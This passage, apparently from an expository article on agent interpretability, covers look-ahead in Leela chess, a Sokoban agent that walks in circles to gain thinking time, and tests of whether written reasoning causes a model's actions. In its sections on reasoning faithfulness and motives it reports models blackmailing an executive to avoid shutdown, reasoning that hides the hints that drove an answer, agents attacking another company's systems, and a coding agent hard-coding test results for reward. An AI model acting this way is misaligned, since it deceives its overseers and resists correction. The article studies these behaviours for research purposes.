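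The three kinds of evidence agree, but they come from positions chosen to make look-ahead likely. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. This was true of 47 percent of the original collection, and the results were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Leela may well choose its move by simpler means in an ordinary position.

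Even when the network looks ahead, the result may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens, which applies Leela's output calculation to each layer in turn to show which move the network would make if it stopped there. They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

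A middle layer could solve a forgotten puzzle by luck, because most of the winning moves are checks or captures, which earlier layers tend to favor in Sandmann and colleagues' examples. They therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, although the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. In 63 percent of cases, the right move was still ahead after the last attention step, so in those cases the switch to a wrong move happened in the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately.

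The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. Later layers gave more weight to safe features of a position and less to aggressive ones. When the researchers steered the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The network's value output favored the winning move in 97 percent of them, but the policy output doesn't use it. Someone who predicted the network's move from its look-ahead alone would have been wrong in all of these positions.

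### Similar training, different computations

The maze agent and the Sokoban agents learned by related actor-critic methods, without a model of their environment. The maze agent appears to act on competing tendencies, while the Sokoban agents build possible routes internally and replace one with another. Knowing only the name of the training algorithm, nobody could have predicted this difference.

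The difference may come from the tasks. Heading up and to the right worked in nearly every maze the first agent trained on, whereas no single direction solves Sokoban, and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. The difference may also come from the networks, since DRC's repeated updates allow time for a plan to develop. But Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent whose network isn't recurrent, so repeated updates aren't necessary. No one has varied the task and the network separately in a way that would settle the question.

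Leela's policy learned to match the visit counts of a search, and it ended up with both look-ahead and a preference for safe moves. Either can override the other within a single forward pass, so it is more useful to ask whether a plan decided a particular action than whether the agent plans.

The Sokoban plans also show that planning doesn't require internal actions in the full sense. The network selects one path over others depending on the state of the board, and this selection affects later moves. But training adjusted the kernels using gradients, not by trying different paths in different runs and comparing the rewards.

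### Web agents that invent buttons

Researchers can lay a network's activations over the fixed grid of the board games, but they have no such grid for a language model that browses the web. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the same methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. The prompt listed the actions available on the page at each step, but in 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions, the agent named something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

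A probe could often predict these errors before the agent began writing. Given one invalid action and one valid one, it gave the invalid one a higher risk score 80 percent of the time. Steering along a probe's direction as the agent began to name the page element corrected up to 85 percent of the invalid actions but made 7 percent of the valid ones invalid. In 1,000 actions with the same error rate, that would reduce invalid actions from 326 to about 96.

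Editing components worked much less well. The best combination strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three feed-forward layers. It corrected 8.9 percent of the invalid actions and made 2.4 percent of the valid ones invalid, a net gain of about 13 valid actions in the same 1,000. Amplifying single feed-forward layers tenfold did produce invalid actions. However, the agent's natural mistakes were sensible names for things the page lacked, while amplifying one of the layers produced a meaningless string of characters, so that intervention did not reproduce the fault the researchers wanted to explain.

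Successful steering doesn't explain the errors either. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from a structured data format to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction they had found depended on how the prompt presented the choices, so it can't simply represent a tendency to invent page elements. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that best separated valid from invalid actions weren't clearly related to the errors.

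Finding a good contrast was also difficult. Removing the agent's chosen action from the list caused the agent to invent one in only 38 percent of cases. Once two runs differ by one action, the agent is on a different page with a different history in each, so the runs are no longer comparable.

Patching showed that the list matters. When the agent was likely to invent a "Search" element, adding noise to the list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. But the researchers couldn't identify which entries were responsible. Valid choices also didn't always come from the list. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could copy its name from the record of past actions.

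## Testing whether written reasoning led to the action

Unlike the maze and Sokoban agents, a language-model agent can write out reasons before it acts. If reward training has shaped the model, this written reasoning is the clearest candidate for a series of internal actions, since each token usually meets all four conditions. The text may explain the action poorly, however, even though it reads like an explanation. The activations may already determine the action before the model writes any reasons, in which case the text has no effect on it. Or the text may affect the action but leave out whatever shaped the text.

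Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, explain why an agent can ignore its own reports. They trained agents to search a simulated building for a particular duck and to output a message about their beliefs at each step. Including the message in the next input wasn't enough to make the agents use it, because their memory already held the same information. During training, the researchers therefore sometimes reset the memory to an earlier point in the run, so that only the message carried what the agent had learned since.

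Roy and colleagues distinguish two standards for an agent's reports. A report is correlationally faithful if the agent's behavior agrees with it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behavior to match. Written reasoning can easily be correlationally faithful without being causally faithful, because a language model can also read the prompt and may be able to work out the action from it without using the reasoning.

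### Replacing a sentence

Suppose a customer asks an agent for the price of a machine part. The agent can answer from a price list in its files or search the web. It writes, "This price list is two years old," and a few sentences later it runs a search. To test whether the sentence led to the search, a researcher keeps the earlier reasoning fixed and has the model continue from the sentence 100 times. The researcher then has the model replace the sentence with one that means something different and continue from there, also 100 times. The agent searches in 80 of the continuations with the original sentence and 35 of those without it.

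The difference is 45 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. The sentence made a search more likely, but the agent sometimes searched without it and sometimes didn't search even with it. If the sentence never discourages a search, about 56 percent of the searches that followed it (45 out of 80) happened because of it. The test can't show whether this particular search was one of them.

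If the sentence is only deleted from the finished text, the model still reads what it wrote next, perhaps "so I should look up the current price", and would probably search almost as often as before. Someone might then conclude that the age of the list didn't matter, although the model wrote the later sentence because of it. Resampling avoids this mistake by having the model rewrite everything that follows.

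The result resembles an advantage computed by counting a run as 1 if the agent searches and 0 if it doesn't. If the model writes this sentence, or one with the same meaning, 20 percent of the time at this point, the value just before the sentence is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.44, and the sentence's advantage is 0.80 − 0.44 = 0.36. The resampling difference is larger, at 0.45, because it compares the sentence only with its alternatives, while the value also includes runs that contain the sentence. If the model wrote the sentence 95 percent of the time, the advantage would be only about 0.02, but the difference would still be 0.45. A sentence can therefore have a small advantage even when the action depends heavily on it.

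The advantage used in training also measures reward rather than the sentence's effect on the action. If the old price was still correct and the search wasted time, the sentence would have a negative advantage even though it made the search more likely.

### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten math problems that the model solved in 25 to 75 percent of attempts and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. They sampled 100 continuations from each sentence and compared the final answers with those from runs in which the model wrote something sufficiently different instead. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

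Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered its approach changed the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations mattered most, however, when measured by forced answering, an older method that interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method attributes the effect to the step that produces a number, even if an earlier plan had made that step almost inevitable.

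In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, and its chance of ending with the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this change because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

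As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was 0.20, so the two methods agree only loosely on which sentences influenced which. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. An average solution has about 4,200 tokens and 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would produce about 30 million tokens.

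### Ideas that come back

A model may write the same idea again after someone replaces the sentence that stated it. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 runs without the sentence about the price list, the agent mentions the list's age later on. It searches in 27 of those 30 runs and in 8 of the other 70. The agent searches in 35 percent of all the runs without the original sentence, but in only 11 percent of the runs where the idea never appears.

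Macar, Bogdan and colleagues made this stricter comparison in *Thought Branches* (2025). They kept replacing sentences until an idea no longer came back, and called the number of replacements the idea's resilience. A weakness of the comparison is that runs that never return to an idea may differ in other ways. For example, in many of the 70 runs the agent might answer at once and never have time to consider a search.

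They also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence changes its effect. In one scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote or took from other runs mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the model produced at that same point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. An edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is irrelevant, since the edit may have failed because it didn't fit the surrounding text.

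### What the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it, and researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 25 to 39 percent of the cases where they had demonstrably used it.

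Models also give unfaithful reasons without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training.

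A cause can influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that text, and had it continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the text, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence.

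The text therefore affected the answer, although readers could not have learned about the hint from it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to backtrack, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues selected questions on which the hint worked, so the result shows how hints can influence reasoning but not how often they do.

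They found a similar pattern when a model decided whether to interview job candidates. The resumes were identical except for names that suggested a candidate's sex and ethnicity. Models almost never mention either trait in their reasoning about hiring. The researchers grouped the model's sentences by meaning and measured how much the probability of an interview changed from just before to just after the sentences in each group. This is the advantage from the price example, with an interview counted as 1. For example, sentences that called the candidate overqualified made an interview less likely. In a separate statistical analysis, the model's sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference between Black women and White men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight resumes.

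### Choices that a probe can predict in advance

If the activations already determine an action before the model starts to reason, replacing sentences in its reasoning should hardly affect the action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early choices in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether a model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of the two benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random run with a tool call above a random run without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The early predictions matched those from the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

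A probe could make some of these predictions by detecting that none of the available tools fits the request, before the model has used that information. The researchers therefore steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference in activations between runs with and without a tool call. With reasoning turned on, the strongest steering changed the action in 11 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector of similar size from an unrelated task changed no actions.

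The steered models often wrote reasons for the new action. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was one for setting the volume. Without steering, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and the model did so.

These experiments show that a direction present before the reasoning can influence the action. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so it is unclear whether the activations at that early point are sufficient on their own.

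How much a probe can predict depends on whether the model needs to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models on four tasks with two possible answers. The table gives its results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Probe's AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
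| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the model's accuracy most. The other four models also had their lowest AUC on that task, between 0.69 and 0.78.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models therefore usually didn't need the text to reach their answers. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though a probe could predict the original answers almost perfectly in advance. It is therefore too strong to say that the models had already decided.

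Large models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a second language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On fairly easy questions from a general-knowledge test, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap was also smaller on the hard questions, but it didn't disappear.

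A choice can also become fixed partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often switch from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged, and stopping the models once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little effect on performance. Resampling one of those later sentences would show no effect even if earlier sentences had determined the answer. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of agents that can decline to act, probes at four points in the reasoning indicated that the decision formed late.

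The timing of a probe also affects what it can detect. Just before a model names a possible answer, its activations must contain that name whether or not it will choose that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the upcoming mention from the final choice by looking at moments when a model was about to mention an answer it would later reject. On a synthetic reasoning task, a probe identified the answer Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention 96.6 percent of the time. A probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance.

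Han and colleagues used a different model, task and type of probe and found instead that the final answer was easier to detect than the next answer mentioned. The warning applies mainly to probes used during the reasoning. It matters less for Esakkiraja's and Cox's probes, which use activations from before the reasoning, when the model isn't about to name its choice.

Reasoning sometimes overrides a model's early leaning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second language model to answer questions about Qwen3-8B's activations. In five of six runs that ended with the correct answer, the second model still indicated "walk" just before Qwen3-8B committed to driving. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few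 runs, and the method is sensitive to wording. In a check where the answer should have been readable from the activations, an open question succeeded in 2 of 16 cases, while a choice between "walk" and "drive" succeeded in 11.

Training can weaken the link between reasoning and action, because rewarding correct answers favors a model that gets the answer right even when its written reasoning contains a mistake.

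### Tracing sampled reasoning back to components

Resampling identifies influential sentences but not the components that led the model to write them. The attribution methods for a single forward pass can't follow an effect through the written text because they rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would change a later number. A sampled token doesn't change by small amounts. If a component slightly raises the logit of the word "old", the program will usually draw the same word as before and occasionally a different one, so these methods can't compute a gradient through the sampling step.

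Policy-gradient training faces the same obstacle, and one researcher has proposed borrowing its solution. Give a component a dial z, which is 1 when the component has its normal activation and 0 when it has the activation from a contrasting input. Let F be 1 if the agent searches and 0 otherwise. The effect of turning the dial on the average outcome is

∂E[F]/∂z = E[F · Σ ∂log p(aₜ | earlier tokens; z)/∂z], with the sum running over all tokens aₜ in the run.

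Training uses the same formula with a weight in place of z. The formula works because a small change in z changes how often the model writes each token, even though a token itself can't change slightly. The proposal averages this slope over values of z from 0 to 1, a technique called integrated gradients.

In the price example, suppose a component adds 1 to the logit of writing the sentence about the list's age, treated as a single choice. At full strength, the model writes the sentence 20 percent of the time, and the slope is 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.072. With the component off, the model writes it 8.4 percent of the time, and the slope is 0.035. Averaged over all settings from off to full strength, the slope is 0.052. This equals the true effect of removing the component, which lowers the rate of searching from 44 to 38.8 percent. The slope at full strength alone would have overstated this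 effect.

The estimate can be very noisy. If the component affected only that one sentence, about 30 runs would be enough for the slope at full strength to be twice its standard error. If it also affected 1,000 other word choices just as strongly, and none of them mattered to the search, the same precision would take about 30,000 runs. Switching the component off and counting searches would take about 700 runs with it and 700 without it, however long the reasoning was. But a researcher would have to repeat that comparison for every component, while the policy gradient gives slopes for all of them from the same runs.

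The researcher who proposed the method had not implemented it. A reader doubted that it would work on long reasoning, where one early word can change everything that follows. The researcher replied that no method could estimate the effects well if the effects themselves were chaotic, but that comparing many runs with and without the component might work better if only the gradient estimate was chaotic.

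Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, implemented a closely related method, which they call integrated policy gradient. They used it on neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in small open models that solve math and science problems. The method multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by an advantage based on the outcome, such as whether the answer was correct, and sums the results over the run. It then averages these sums as the activation goes from a baseline to its actual value. Li and colleagues report that the selected components matched causal effects better than those chosen by competing methods, and that amplifying them could improve reasoning.

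Their version saves computation by scoring text from the intact model at every setting of the dial. The original proposal samples new text at each setting. Their scores are approximations because the model would often write something else with a component turned down. They average the scores over a set of questions to find components that matter for reasoning in general. To explain one agent's search, we would need to compute scores for that situation and check that changing the highest-scoring components changes how often the agent searches.

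### From a stated reason to a motive

People often want to know both which sentence influenced an agent and what the agent was trying to achieve. In August 2026, for example, METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

Reasoning text rarely shows which motive led to an action. Suppose a coding agent writes, "This will get a higher reward," then hard-codes the expected test results. If replacing that sentence lowers the rate of hard-coding from 80 to 35 percent, the sentence influenced the action. But the drop is consistent with any motive the sentence could reflect, from valuing reward for its own sake to imitating texts about AI.

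To separate these motives, researchers need situations where the motives lead to different actions. For example, they could tell the agent that nobody will score the run. An agent that values reward would then have less reason to hard-code the results, while one that sees passing the tests as its task would probably still hard-code them. A single such comparison can't rule out imitation, because an agent that imitates a reward-seeker might also stop hard-coding them.

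A model's stated motive needs testing because it may have little effect on the model's action. In the blackmail experiments, the models sometimes wrote that their own survival came before other ethical considerations, which suggests that they blackmailed the executive to avoid being shut down. Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail runs from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four replacements. Removing them changed the outcome by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of two to four percentage points for an evenly balanced choice between two actions. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

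This is evidence that writing about survival did little to cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues don't treat their result as definitive. A tendency toward self-preservation could still have influenced the plan through the activations, even if the model never wrote about it. A more direct test would be to remove the planned shutdown from the emails but keep the affair. If the models blackmailed the executive just as often, self-preservation would be a poor explanation, whatever reasons they wrote.

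## Comparing the internal-action explanation with its rivals

We can compare explanations of how an agent computed a choice in the same way as motives, by finding situations in which they predict different behavior. Suppose the mouse stands still at the junction for two steps, then goes left and reaches the cheese. Four explanations fit what it did:

- A learned response to features: the sight of a junction raises the logit for staying put for a couple of steps, and then the cheese component turns the mouse left.
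- Maximization of learned value: the mouse estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate, which was waiting at first and going left afterward.
- Planning inside a fixed computation: the network runs the same operations at every step to lay out routes, and the mouse moves once a finished route points left.
- Selection of internal actions: at each step, the mouse picks between computing more and moving. It picked computing twice because doing so at similar junctions in training had led to higher returns.

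| Explanation | The mouse gets extra computing time first | Delay costs more and the mouse trains again | Researchers remove a component | The maze is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned response | It still pauses | The pause fades everywhere, because it never earned anything | Without the junction detector, it turns left at once | It pauses at anything that looks like a junction |
| Learned value | It still pauses, unless the time changes its estimates | Its estimate for waiting falls, so it moves sooner | Scrambled estimates change both the pause and the turn | It follows its highest estimate, even if that is wrong |
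| Planning in a fixed computation | It moves at once, because the route is ready | It may favor shorter routes, but still pauses until a route is finished | Damage to the plan spoils long routes more than short ones | It joins familiar steps into new routes, up to some length |
| Internal actions | It moves at once, because more computing would add little | It pauses less, and stops first where pausing helps least | Without the part that selects computing, it moves early and gets hard choices wrong | It pauses longer where its first choice is unreliable, if it can recognize such places |

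Giving the mouse extra computing time can distinguish planning from a learned response, but not planning from internal actions, because both explanations predict that the mouse will move at once. To separate these two, researchers would have to raise the penalty for delay, retrain the mouse, and see where the pauses disappear. The higher penalty has no effect until the mouse trains again.

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. An agent could work out routes within each step and also choose how many steps to use for this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers behind the Sokoban studies, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that trained networks probably also contain simpler tendencies, such as moving right. He thought the Sokoban agent might have some too, although its training had strongly favored planning.

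### The agent that walks in circles

The DRC network that plays Sokoban does something similar to the mouse's pause. It sometimes walks away from where it started and comes back before pushing any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels, defining a circle as any stretch in which the agent returned to an earlier position without touching a box. Most began within the first five steps of a level.

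Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and the discount factor was 0.97, so a two-step circle also lowered the value of everything that followed by about 6 percent. This gave the agent a reason to hurry, which counts against the explanation that it circles because delay makes no difference.

The agent might be confused. A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a LessWrong post about the work, suggested that the behavior could come from a "confusion" shard, a learned habit that takes over when the agent has no clear plan.

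The researchers think the agent circles to gain computing time. The network updates three times per move, so a four-step circle gives it twelve more updates before it has to risk a push it can't undo.

To test this, they gave the agent computing time without making it walk. The agent had no action for standing still, so they showed it the same observation repeatedly and didn't carry out its moves. Six of these thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the early circles. In another test, whenever the agent was about to begin a circle of N steps, they gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of the levels, the agent's path then matched the one it had taken after the real circle for at least 30 steps. The median solution in the training levels is 30 steps long.

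Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary on their institute's website, that 82 percent of circles disappeared in this second test. More precisely, the agent didn't circle during the next N steps in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 98.8 percent after a real circle. The researchers had merged overlapping circles into one, which probably inflates the figure for real circles. Still, in about one case in six, the agent circled even though it had been given the computing time.

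Six thinking steps also raised the share of levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. The agent solved 6.9 percent of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.2 percent only without them. It solved another 19 percent either way but earned a higher return with the extra steps, and in 5 percent it solved the level either way but earned a lower return with them. Beyond six steps, the success rate leveled off or declined slightly.

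On the newly solved levels, the agent placed its first three boxes later with the extra time than without it, and the fourth sooner. Without the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps earlier and often blocked another box by doing so. Part of the gain seems to have come from preventing a disastrous push in the first few moves. But the first box normally reached a target after more than six steps, so the agent must often have found a better order for the boxes as well.

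### What the test leaves undecided

After a circle, the agent sees exactly what it saw before. If it then acts differently and isn't choosing at random, the difference must come from its memory. The circle therefore changed the network's internal state, but the change needn't have been useful. A memory of having just gone right could also stop the agent from going right again.

Probes give some evidence that the agent circles when its plan is poor. Taufeeque and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases with few false alarms. On hard levels, their probe for the box plan scored 51.1 percent at the start of a circle and 68.1 percent at the same point in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 elsewhere.

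The researchers take the faster rise as a sign that the agent uses circles to improve its plan, but the rise could also be faster because a worse plan has more room to improve. In both cases the score closed about 2 percent of the gap to 100 with each step, so circling may be no better for the plan than spending the time any other way. That would still fit the computing-time explanation, in which the advantage of circling is that the agent can't ruin the level while it does so.

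It is harder to tell whether training kept the circles because they raised the return or merely failed to remove them. The agent has to move at every step, even when its plan is unfinished. If its preferred route changes while it is walking, it will turn back, and its path will look like a circle. Thinking steps would remove these circles too, because the plan would settle before the agent moved. The confusion and gaining-time explanations therefore predict the same result in the main test.

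In one level that the researchers built, the agent circled in this way. It had two equally good ways to reach a box, and it took three steps to the right before returning to the start and going left. When the researchers used a probe to strengthen one route in the network's activations, the agent took that route without turning back. The agent probably circles because the network takes time to suppress a rival path. In another level, where a box could be pushed along two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network suppressed one of them only at the agent's second move.

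The researchers also retrained the network with an added action for doing nothing. The penalty for each move was still 0.1, while the penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1 in different versions. They reasoned that an agent stalling on purpose would switch to the action with the smaller penalty. The agent did switch, and the total number of stalling steps stayed about the same, or fell slightly, as the penalty for doing nothing was reduced.

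This result shows that most of the walking was unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out confusion. Doing nothing on a useless step loses less reward than walking, whatever caused the step, so training would favor it in a confused agent as well. The steady total also isn't strong evidence that the agent ignores the reward it loses by thinking. An agent that considered this loss might think more when the loss was smaller, but every step of delay still reduced the value of later rewards by 3 percent, and extra time stops helping after about six steps.

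Some circles clearly have nothing to do with gaining time. Once a level has become unsolvable, the agent often circles until the time limit, though more computation couldn't help. The retraining comparison excluded these circles. A probe also couldn't reliably detect from the activations whether the agent was in a circle. It scored 31.0 percent, while always predicting a circle would have scored 12.8 percent. The network may therefore have no clear internal record that it is stalling, and saying that it "decided to take more time" is probably too strong.

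Training only weakly discourages short circles. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent with a network that has no memory, which almost never circled. They argue that training can therefore remove circles that do serious harm, and probably those that do moderate harm. But an agent without memory that returns to an earlier position will repeat the same moves and never finish the level. A two-step circle does much less harm to the DRC agent, so training discouraged it less.

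The later study also offers a new version of the idea that the agent has no reason to hurry. Activity in the path channels resembles an estimate of value, but it doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. Learned value is therefore a poor explanation of how the agent times its first push.

Another reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the agent was using the extra time to plan. Repeating a layer makes a network effectively deeper, so the agent might instead have been extracting more complex features from the board. The later study makes this less likely, since it traced how each update extends routes from boxes and targets. This supports the view that the agent plans during the extra time, but it doesn't settle why the agent takes that time.

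Two further experiments would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could block a circle just as it begins by forcing the agent to make its best move that doesn't lead back. If the agent then solved fewer levels, and giving it thinking steps restored its success rate, the circles would have been useful. Researchers could also retrain the agent on levels where extra time never changes the result. The circles should then disappear if they had persisted because they were useful, but if they are a side effect of unfinished plans, they should remain about as common as before whenever the plan is equally poor.

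### An external action with an internal effect

According to the computing-time explanation, the agent chooses an external action for its internal effect. Each step of a circle moves the agent to another square and reduces its reward, so the step isn't an internal action under the four-part test. But a full circle leaves the level as it was and changes only the agent's memory and the clock.

The cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, meaning external actions an agent performs to change its own computational state. They studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and place falling pieces. For example, a player might turn a piece on the screen to see whether it fits, because that is easier than imagining it turned.

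Epistemic actions can look like mistakes. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that as players improved, they undid a larger share of their moves while also playing faster. If players undid moves mainly because they were confused, that share should have fallen with practice.

The same comparison would be informative for the Sokoban agent. If the agent circled more often in later saved versions of the network, as its success rate rose, confusion would be a less likely explanation. This wouldn't prove that circling helps, since a stronger agent might circle more because it finds more routes and switches back and forth between them.

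Almost any move by an agent with a memory changes its internal state, so a loose definition would make every move epistemic and the term useless. A stricter test counts a move as epistemic only if the agent would not make it when it already had the internal benefit. Most of the early circles pass this test, because they disappeared when the agent was given thinking steps. The test excludes a push that solves the level, because the agent would have to make that push however long it had already thought.

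### The objection that anything can be called an action

The same worry applies to internal actions, because a critic can argue that any computation can be redescribed as a series of actions. For example, one could say that the DRC network chooses a second update, then a third, and then chooses to move. This description fits every step of every level, so no observation could count against it. If the internal-action explanation of the circles only redescribes the computation in this way, it doesn't explain them.

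The internal-action explanation is useful when it predicts when computation starts and stops. If training kept the circles because they help, they should occur where the extra time raises the return by more than the delay reduces it. With a discount factor of 0.97, a two-step circle has to raise the later return by about 6 percent to be worthwhile, even before counting the step penalty. With a factor of 0.9, it would have to raise it by about 23 percent, so retraining at that discount should remove circles first on levels where two more steps make little difference. Saying that the network chooses to make a second and third update gives no such prediction, because it always makes three.

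By the same arithmetic, the agent shouldn't stall for long on every level. A six-step delay would have to raise the later return by 20 percent to be worthwhile. Six thinking steps raised the share of levels solved from 76.6 to 81.3 percent, a relative increase of only 6 percent. This calculation ignores that they also shortened some solutions, but the gap is large enough that stalling should help only on some levels.

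The prediction is easier to test in agents whose designers built in a choice between acting and planning. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), an agent learning to navigate could either act or imagine a sequence of actions drawn from its own policy. It learned to plan when planning was beneficial. A description of only the agent's movements would omit this choice, which training shaped.

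The internal-action explanation can also help researchers decide where to intervene. If the agent circles to gain time, they can stop a circle by giving the agent time, without editing its plan or knowing which route it will take. Adding thinking steps stopped the circling in most cases. An explanation based on a learned response would instead lead researchers to look for the feature that triggers the circle and remove the component that detects that feature.

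A critic could accept all this and still say that the word "action" is unnecessary, because the predictions come from the claims that the agent selects among alternatives and that training credited the selection with the return. This is reasonable, and someone who states those two claims directly can drop the word without losing anything. But the critic would then be accepting that the claims can be false, contrary to the objection.

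Hanna and Corrado draw a related distinction between thinking as a computation the policy performs and as an action it selects. They classify the DRC network's planning as computation, which is right for the updates the network makes before each move. The circles are harder to classify, because the policy may select a move to get more of those updates.

For some networks, the internal-action description adds nothing. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes by applying the same layers repeatedly. As Garriga-Alonso explained on AXRP, the network fills in every open square with walls on three sides, and repeats this until only the route to the goal is left. If each round fills one square of every dead end, a maze whose longest dead end has 12 squares takes 12 rounds, and further rounds change nothing.

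The rule for filling dead ends explains both the route and the time it takes to appear. The network doesn't choose how many rounds to run. In training, the program ran it for a random number of rounds, then scored its answer against correct solutions rather than using a return. Calling the rounds actions would add nothing to this explanation, and the same is true of any network that runs the same fixed steps on every input.

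### A checklist for judging an explanation

The following checks apply to any explanation of an agent's choice. A fairly good explanation may pass only some of them, as the example of the circling agent shows.

1. Does it name the alternatives? "The agent circles to gain computing time" should come with its rivals, including a route that changes partway and a habit that training never removed. An explanation with no named rival can seem well supported by evidence that fits every rival equally well.
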